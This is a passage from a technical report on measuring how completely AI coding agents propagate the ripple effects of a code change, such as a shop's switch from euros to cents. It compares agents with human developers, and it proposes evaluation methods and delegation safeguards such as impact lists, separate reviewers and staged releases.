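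If the shop renames `order_total`, a reductive rule could search for the old name, though this wouldn't find the threshold. An additive rule could require a new script in the `migrations` folder, but it couldn't show whether the script converts the old orders correctly.

When researchers plant sites that need updating, they know part of the answer in advance. They might add a second template that fetches the order total by a name in a string, then check whether the agent updates it. According to Waseem and colleagues, the benchmark SmellBench tests refactoring this way, by adding known design flaws to code from real projects. No published benchmark appears to plant sites specifically to measure how completely agents handle ripple effects.

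Planting can also show whether a test suite would detect an omission. Raghavendra and colleagues disabled the code under test and checked whether the agents' new tests then failed. In one task, they replaced a function that processes email with a version that does nothing and returns 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test for messages the program had already handled, where 0 is the correct result, so the test passed with both versions. Similarly, the shop could restore the old threshold after the switch to cents and see whether any test fails.

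Counterexample search works best when the two versions should behave identically. After the switch to cents, every total will differ, and so will the amounts in the shop's exported data. The verifiers would need to know which differences the shop intended before they could look for unintended ones, such as a 20-euro order that now ships free.

### Why 95 percent recall is not enough

An agent that updates 95 percent of the necessary places may still leave many jobs unfinished. Suppose a change has ten sites, the agent has a 95 percent chance of updating each one, and the results at different sites are independent. The chance that it updates all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. For other cases, the chances are:

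| Number of sites | 90% per site | 95% per site | 99% per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

To complete 95 percent of the ten-site changes, the agent would need to update each site with a probability of about 99.5 percent.

Real omissions are rarely independent. One text search may find all the callers, and one misunderstanding may cause several omissions. An agent with 95 percent recall on ten-site changes misses an average of half a site per change. Half of its changes are incomplete if it never misses more than one site in the same change, but only 5 percent are incomplete if it always misses either all ten or none. The share of complete changes could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent, so researchers have to count complete changes directly.

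All-or-nothing scoring hides how close a run came to passing. In SWE Refactor Bench, 18 runs failed exactly one fixed check and scored zero, the same as an untouched repository. Five of these runs, each by a different model, were on PyCryptodome, a Python encryption library. Each passed 380 of 381 checks but produced a package with an empty description, which would leave the project's public download page blank. The migration is incomplete without the description, but a developer could add it in minutes.

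### Estimating what nobody found

To calculate recall, researchers need to know how many sites there are, but their list of sites may be incomplete. Capture-recapture can estimate the total. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. Researchers who study software inspection, in which people read code to find defects, have used it since the 1990s to estimate how many defects the readers missed.

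Suppose two reviewers search a repository separately for places that a change affects. The first finds 12 and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different sites. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If that reviewer also found two-thirds of all the sites, then the 10 are two-thirds of the total, which must be 15:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

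The reviewers have found 14 sites, so about one remains unseen. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had only seven sites in common, the estimate would be about 17 in total, with two unseen.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a site the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. Two copies of the same model violate this assumption because they tend to notice and overlook the same things. Suppose there are 15 sites, and the model finds ten of them 90 percent of the time and never finds the other five. Each copy finds about nine sites, and they have about 8.1 in common. The estimate is (9 × 9)/8.1 = 10, which covers only the sites this model can find, so the search seems nearly finished while five sites remain.

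Repeated runs of a model tend to succeed and fail together. In Raghavendra and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 in Codex completed 43.5 percent of its attempts. If its three attempts at each task had been independent and equally likely to succeed, all three would have succeeded on about 8 percent of the tasks, but they did on 29 percent. This is partly because some tasks are easy for any model, but sites that are easy to find also make runs overlap more than capture-recapture assumes.

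Hong and colleagues' figures for their verifiers allow a more direct check. The two that used Claude Opus 5 found differences in 49 and 47 of the 88 submissions. All six verifiers together found differences in 60, including at least four that both Opus verifiers had missed. The Opus verifiers therefore caught at most 56 between them, so they had at least 40 in common. Capture-recapture would estimate at most (49 × 47)/40, or about 58, faulty submissions, which is fewer than the 60 the six verifiers had already found. The two Opus verifiers had different instructions and effort settings, so identical verifiers might have overlapped more.

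Using reviewer models from different developers should reduce the risk of an estimate that is too low, although those models may still share some weaknesses. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer reads only code and the other only documentation, because they will find few sites in common. Each reviewer should therefore search the whole repository, and researchers should treat the estimate as a minimum if the reviewers are similar.

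Planted sites give a second estimate of the number of real sites, one that doesn't depend on agreement between reviewers. If the reviewers find 8 of 10 planted sites and 12 real ones, they have probably found about 80 percent of the real ones too, which again gives a total of 15 real sites. This works only if the planted sites are about as hard to find as the real ones.

### A possible evaluation

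An evaluation could combine these methods in seven steps:

1. **Choose the changes.** Take 100 change requests from private repositories, so that no model can remember the solutions. Half should alter what the program does, like the switch to cents, and half should preserve it, like replacing a library.
2. **Write conditions.** Two engineers separately list conditions that the finished repository must meet, such as "the total and the threshold use the same unit", then settle their differences. The engineers also label each condition by how an agent could discover it: reading the code, running it, studying past commits or understanding its meaning.
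3. **Plant sites.** Add three places to each repository that the change will affect: a caller, an entry in a settings file and a paragraph of documentation. Make sure that the tests available to the agent still pass if it overlooks them.
4. **Test the scoring.** Score the untouched repository, a complete solution, a complete solution with a different design, and one with a single site left out. The scoring should accept only the second and third.
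5. **Run the agents.** Give each agent the full repository, its history and the ability to run tests, and let it attempt every change three times. In half of the runs, stop the agent after the seed change and ask what else must change, then let it continue. The answers measure anticipation, and the other runs show whether the question itself affects the result.
6. **Search for omissions.** Give each finished repository to three agents from different developers, and have an engineer confirm what they find. Add any new condition to the list and score all the agents again. Use the planted sites and the overlap between reviewers to estimate how much is still missing.
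7. **Report the measures separately.** Publish the test results, the recall for each kind of site, the share of complete changes and the number of unneeded edits.

With 100 changes, a result of 60 percent complete would have a margin of error of about ten points. That is precise enough to distinguish a weak agent from a strong one, but not to rank agents with similar scores.

For the shop's switch to cents, the report on the two agents described at the beginning could look like this, assuming that no test covers shipping or loyalty points:

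| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's tests | All pass | All pass |
| Sites updated | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Change complete | No | No |
| Unneeded edits | 1 | 0 |
| Sites missed | Threshold, migration script, weak test | Threshold |

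## Delegating maintenance to agents

Neither agent finished the shop's switch to cents, but a human programmer might not have either. People also overlook effects of their changes, so before a team hands its maintenance to agents, it should compare them with the people who would otherwise do the work.

### How much people miss

Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, followed a project at the telecom company Ericsson for four years. As part of their normal planning, the developers predicted which classes they would have to change for each new requirement. The researchers then compared the predictions with the edits the developers made. Jönsson and Lindvall give the results for the system's 136 classes:

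| | Developers changed the class | Developers left it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 30 | 0 |
| Not predicted | 64 | 42 |

Every class the developers listed changed, so precision was 1. But they listed only 30 of the 94 classes that changed, so recall was 0.32 and F1 was 0.48. For some requirements, they changed up to seven times as many classes as they had predicted. They also didn't know how well they had predicted, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to their accuracy.

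An agent that scores above 0.48 on another test doesn't necessarily anticipate changes better than these developers. The developers changed 69 percent of all classes, so predicting that every class would change would have given an F1 of 0.82. RIPPLE and katIA had to find a few methods in a whole project, which is harder. The developers eventually changed the 64 classes they hadn't predicted, so poor anticipation doesn't always lead to incomplete work.

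Bugs that developers fixed more than once are better evidence of what people leave unfinished. In 2012, Park and colleagues looked for such bugs in two years of work on Mozilla and two parts of Eclipse. Depending on the project, 22 to 33 percent of the bugs had fixes in more than one revision. The share of incomplete fixes is somewhat lower, because developers sometimes split a fix on purpose.

In a longer follow-up in 2017, Park and colleagues also read 200 incomplete fixes. Some developers had forgotten to copy a fix to a parallel version of the code, as happened with Mozilla's limit on font sizes. Others had handled a condition wrongly or left a refactoring unfinished. Between 16 and 46 percent of the later patches were outside the code directly linked to the first patch, so checking only that code would have missed them.

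Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, studied fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled fixes for bugs in released versions were incorrect and affected users. Developers who had never worked on the files involved made 27 percent of the incorrect fixes. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the project is in a similar position, although it can read the files much faster.

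These rates cover all kinds of mistakes, so the rate for omissions alone must be lower. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, also quotes an estimate by the software measurement specialist Capers Jones that about 7 percent of repairs introduce a new defect, and more than 20 percent do in very complex and poorly structured programs.

### Do agents touch fewer files than people?

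If agents often miss ripple effects, their pull requests might change fewer files than people's. Two studies from 2026 tested this on public projects and reached different conclusions.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that people's tended to touch more files. The difference, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.45, which statisticians usually call medium. This means that across all possible pairs of one human and one agent pull request, the share in which the human one touched more files was 45 percentage points higher than the share in which the agent one did.

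Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found almost no difference overall. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects. In the table, a positive number means that the agent's pull requests touched more files than people's:

| Agent | Cliff's delta | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|
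| Claude Code | 0.26 | More files |
| Devin | 0.03 | None that is clear |
| Codex | −0.04 | None that is clear |
| Cursor | −0.13 | Slightly fewer files |
| GitHub Copilot | −0.19 | Fewer files |
| All five | −0.07 | Negligible |

The difference in sampling probably explains much of the disagreement. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues took equal numbers of pull requests by agents and people from the same project and period, while Ogenrwot and Businge did not match them in this way. If agents work more often than people in small projects, where most changes touch one or two files, agents' changes will look narrower in an unmatched sample even if people in those projects make equally narrow changes.

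How narrow or broad agents look also depends on which ones are sampled, since many pull requests from Copilot will make them look narrow and many from Claude Code will make them look broad. Ogenrwot and Businge saw a similar pattern, with more variation for Claude Code and Codex than for the other three agents.

Neither study can show whether the changes were complete, because the researchers didn't know how many files each one should have touched. Developers may also give Copilot smaller jobs. Both samples end by November 2025, so they don't cover the agents of 2026.

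Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also estimated how often merged pull requests introduced bugs. In each of four periods, the rate for agents was similar to the rate for people or slightly lower. They used SZZ, a method that takes the lines changed by a later bug fix and attributes the bug to the commit that last wrote them. In an earlier test, the version they used had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67.

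A more serious problem is that SZZ attributes bugs caused by omissions to the wrong change. Suppose an agent switches the shop's prices to cents but forgets to convert the free-shipping threshold, and a programmer later corrects it from 50 to 5000. SZZ attributes the bug to whoever first wrote the 50, perhaps years earlier, because the agent never touched that line. The low rates for agents are therefore weak evidence that agents rarely make such omissions.

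### What the next task starts from

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026) tests what happens when an agent builds on its own earlier work. The researchers took 100 series of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent did the second and third tasks of each series twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The instructions and hidden tests were the same both times, so the average difference between the two runs shows the effect of the starting code.

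Five coding systems with two language models completed 1,996 such pairs. The table shows how often a task ended with its own tests and all tests from earlier tasks passing:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Started from developers' code | Started from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

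The last row leaves out 28 pairs in which the new task was already done or the researchers could not check whether it was. The large gap in the second row is partly automatic, because a failure left over from an earlier task counts against the new one until the agent repairs it. But the agents also solved the new task itself less often when they started from their own code, by 7.6 percentage points in that row and 5.6 points overall.

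When the agents' code passed the tests from earlier tasks, it was about as good a starting point for further work as the developers' code. The researchers conclude that the disadvantage of building on agents' code comes mainly from unrepaired failures, and they advise teams to rerun the tests from earlier tasks after every change. The agents in the experiment couldn't do this because the tests were hidden from them. Teams that keep these tests in their suites should see fewer unrepaired failures.

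Passing tests was not always enough. In the case where Claude Code had replaced outdated Python 2 names in only one function, the task of accepting "sun" as the end of a weekday range later failed. Eight of the ten tests failed because newer code in the module, unrelated to weekdays, still used those names.

Such cases were uncommon. In 36 of the 619 pairs in the last row, the agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own. The reverse happened in 53 pairs. The researchers looked for warning signs in the agents' earlier changes, including how much other code depended on them and how well they matched past co-changes. None was clearly linked to later failures, but 36 cases are too few to rule out a link.

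The experiment probably understates the problem for large programs. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the typical developer patch changed a single source file, which limits the possible ripple effects. The experiment also doesn't compare agents with ordinary developers, because the researchers kept only series in which the developers' changes passed all the tests that still applied.

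### Outages blamed on AI-written code

Surveys can cover larger systems, but they depend on what managers remember and how they assign blame. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81 percent of whom said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. Respondents estimated that 35 percent of AI-generated code reached users before their teams fully understood it.

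The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging technology, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo benefits if companies believe that AI-written code is hard to debug. That is a reason to look closely at what the questions measured, though it doesn't make the answers false.

The 81 percent is the share of large companies that had even one incident in six months. If each company released 1,000 AI-written changes in that time and one in 600 caused an incident, about 81 percent of companies would have had at least one. Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figure for code written by people, and an incident "linked to" AI tools could have many causes besides a missed ripple effect. The survey is therefore evidence that such incidents are widespread, but not that agents cause more of them per change than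 people do.

### The argument for delegation

Since people also miss effects, a manager might argue for delegation like this:

1. A missed effect does harm only if it gets past the team's checks.
2. Tests and reviewers catch most missed effects.
3. The effects that get past them are no more numerous with agents than with people.
4. Delegating maintenance to agents is therefore no less safe.

An agent that forgets both callers but fixes them after a failed test has only lost time. But an omission can cause trouble before any release, for example when the next agent reads an outdated instruction file and writes new code in the wrong unit. Omissions also differ in how much harm they do, so agents that make the same number of them aren't necessarily equally safe.

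Tests and reviewers may not catch the effects that matter most here. Tests catch many broken callers, but they catch the threshold problem only if somebody has written a test for postage. Reviewers usually look at the diff, which doesn't include a forgotten settings file, so they have to know or suspect that the file should be there.

Some reviewers notice when an agent's change requires edits elsewhere. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a pull request by Codex in which a reviewer asked for another edit, "update the return types on the concrete class implementations too", because the change to the general version of the code also affected the specialised ones. But discussion was usually brief, with a median of one comment on merged pull requests by both agents and people, although some reviewers may have read carefully without commenting.

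Nobody appears to have counted the omissions that escape both tests and review when agents and people do the same maintenance work. The studies of people show that the human standard is low, which helps the case for delegation. The pull request data don't show that agents are worse, but SZZ is poorly suited to finding omissions. Agents may already match people on this measure, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

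### When there is more to review

Even if agents are as careful as people with each change, they can produce many more changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) argues that review is becoming a bottleneck. It cites research in which AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human ones, and another study in which reviewers with AI help found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones.

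Suppose a team makes 50 changes a week and has 25 hours to review them, or half an hour each. If one change in five has an omission that the tests don't catch, and reviewers find 60 percent of these, then four of the week's ten omissions reach users.

Now suppose agents raise the number of changes to 200 a week, while the rate of omissions and the 25 hours for review stay the same. Reviewers then have seven and a half minutes per change. If they find only 30 percent of the omissions, 28 of 40 reach users each week, seven times as many as before, though the team makes only four times as many changes. To keep the number at four, the agents would have to leave an omission in fewer than 3 percent of their changes.

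These numbers are invented, and a real team could hire reviewers or use agents to help them. But the example shows that a product can become less safe even if each change is "no less safe". A team may still accept more omissions to get more work done, but it should do so knowingly and choose tasks where omissions do little harm.

### Two questions about a task

A team can sort its tasks by whether an omission would cause a visible failure and whether the release can be undone. When both are true, the team will probably notice an omission, and can undo the release if it notices only afterward. When neither is true, an omission may spread unnoticed until the damage is permanent.

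| Task | Would an omission raise a failure signal? | Can the team undo the release? | How far to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function in a program with a type checker | Yes, except for names in strings and documents | Yes | Fully, with a text search for the old name |
| Upgrade a library | Often, if tests run the affected code | Usually | Fully if the tests are good, otherwise with a review |
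| Replace a library without changing behaviour | No, because the old one still works | Yes | With a search for anything left of the old library |
| Change the unit of an amount | Only where a test checks the amount | The code, but not orders already shipped | After a person has approved the impact set |
| Change the format of stored data | Often not until the program reads old data | Only with a backup or a reverse conversion | With a trial on a copy of the data and a person in charge of the release |
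| Change what an installed phone app receives | Not in the server's repository | Only on the server | Only while the old format stays available |

The last column is an inference from the two questions, and nobody has tested it as a policy. Safety standards may require companies that make aircraft or car software to carry out an impact analysis whatever the answers are.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' results partly match the table. Projects often merged agents' pull requests that changed dependencies, documentation or build settings, but were less consistent about merging changes to JSON templates, which describe the structure of data. The researchers suggest that a small edit to a template can cause failures elsewhere in a system, and that these are hard to see in review. However, a high merge rate shows only that reviewers accepted the changes, and reviewers can easily accept outdated documentation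 by mistake.

Stored data makes a release much harder to undo. Suppose the shop converts all its old order totals from euros to cents and then takes new orders for a day. If it finds a serious fault and restores the old code, that code reads the cents as euros, so an order of €12.50 appears as €1250. The shop needs a second script to convert everything back, including the new orders, and it has to test that script before the release.

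A team can sometimes change the answers before it delegates. The shop could give amounts in cents their own type, so that a type checker reports an error wherever the code compares them with ordinary numbers, as `shipping_rule` does. An agent could still remove the error by labelling the 50 as cents without converting it, so somebody should check each conversion.

The release would be easier to undo if the shop stored the cents in a new database column and kept filling the old one for a few weeks. During that time, the shop could restore the old code, which would still be able to read the totals from the old column. This takes extra work, including deleting the old column later, but it makes an otherwise permanent change reversible.

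### An impact list before the first edit

A team can ask the agent to list everything it expects to change, with a reason for each item, before it edits anything. When the work is finished, a short script compares the list with the diff. In the shop, the comparison could look like this:

| Item | On the list | In the diff | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout page | Yes | Yes | Review the edit |
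| Free-shipping threshold | Yes | No | Ask why the agent left it alone |
| Export template | No | Yes | Check whether similar files also need an edit |
| Migration script | No | No | The comparison can't reveal it |

This check is most useful for the threshold, because the diff alone would not show a reviewer that the agent had thought of the settings file and then forgotten it. The check would not catch the migration script, because an item the agent never thought of is missing from both.

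Lindvall and Sandahl's results suggest that the first list of predicted changes will often be too short. Jönsson and Lindvall recommend making two predictions, an optimistic one with the least that could change and a conservative one with the most. An agent could do the same with little extra work. A reviewer would expect everything in the optimistic prediction to appear in the diff, and would check the places listed in the conservative one.

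Of the tested methods, StateHarness is the most similar to this check. It makes an agent record a decision about each file that may be affected, but it searches for those files after an edit, and its results come from a system with several other features. No published experiment appears to have tested whether writing an impact list before an edit reduces omissions by coding agents.

### Warnings from past commits

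A tool such as ROSE can warn before a commit that the change leaves out a file that usually changes with the others. But in tests on recorded commits, ROSE rarely detected that one item was missing, so the lack of a warning is very weak evidence that a change is complete.

Real omissions may be even harder to predict than items researchers removed for a test. Park and colleagues used past co-changes to look for places developers had forgotten to change, but precision was low. Co-changes, links in the code and similar code each pointed to different places, and all three together still missed some. Xia and Lo, who tried to improve on these methods, cite Park and colleagues' finding that many recommendation techniques don't work for follow-up fixes.

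This is a reason to use co-change warnings as one source of candidates, not as a check that commits must pass. An agent could investigate each warning by reading the old commits, which takes less of a person's time than a false alarm used to. Whether this would make agents' changes more complete is still untested.

### A separate reviewer

A second agent can search for omissions without tiring. It should use the request and the seed change to list the other edits needed before it sees the full diff. If it reads the diff first, it may only judge the edits that are there. It should also use a different model from the first agent, because two copies of one model tend to overlook the same things.

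Researchers have tested separate reviewers on one kind of work, program migration. Hong and colleagues' verifiers found faults in most of the submissions that had passed every fixed check, which is strong evidence that additional agents can find what tests miss. But those verifiers could compare the new program with the original, while a reviewer of the shop's change has no earlier version that works correctly in cents.

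Kamalı and colleagues propose a broader system in which agents prepare and review each pull request and people decide at fixed points. This is a plan for future research and has not been tested. Among the open problems, they list the risk that a person who approves the work of several agents could come to trust them too much.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users and checks the results before releasing it more widely. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 orders a day, and 30 percent of them normally ship free. It sends 5 percent of all orders, or 100 a day, through the new version. If the threshold is still 50, nearly all 100 ship free. If somebody notices after a day, the shop has paid postage on about 70 orders by mistake, compared with about 1,400 with a full release.

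A staged release catches this error only if somebody watches the share of free orders, because the error doesn't cause crashes. It also can't reveal an outdated documentation page, since customers don't read the page. Experiments with coding agents usually end once the tests have run, so they don't measure how much harm a staged release would prevent.

For changes to shared data, a staged release can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. While both versions of the shop's code use the same database, the new one may store a price as 1250 cents and the old one may read it as €1250. Knight Capital accidentally ran a similar mix, with new code on seven servers and old code on the eighth. Before a staged release, the shop would have to make sure each version could correctly read what the other had written.
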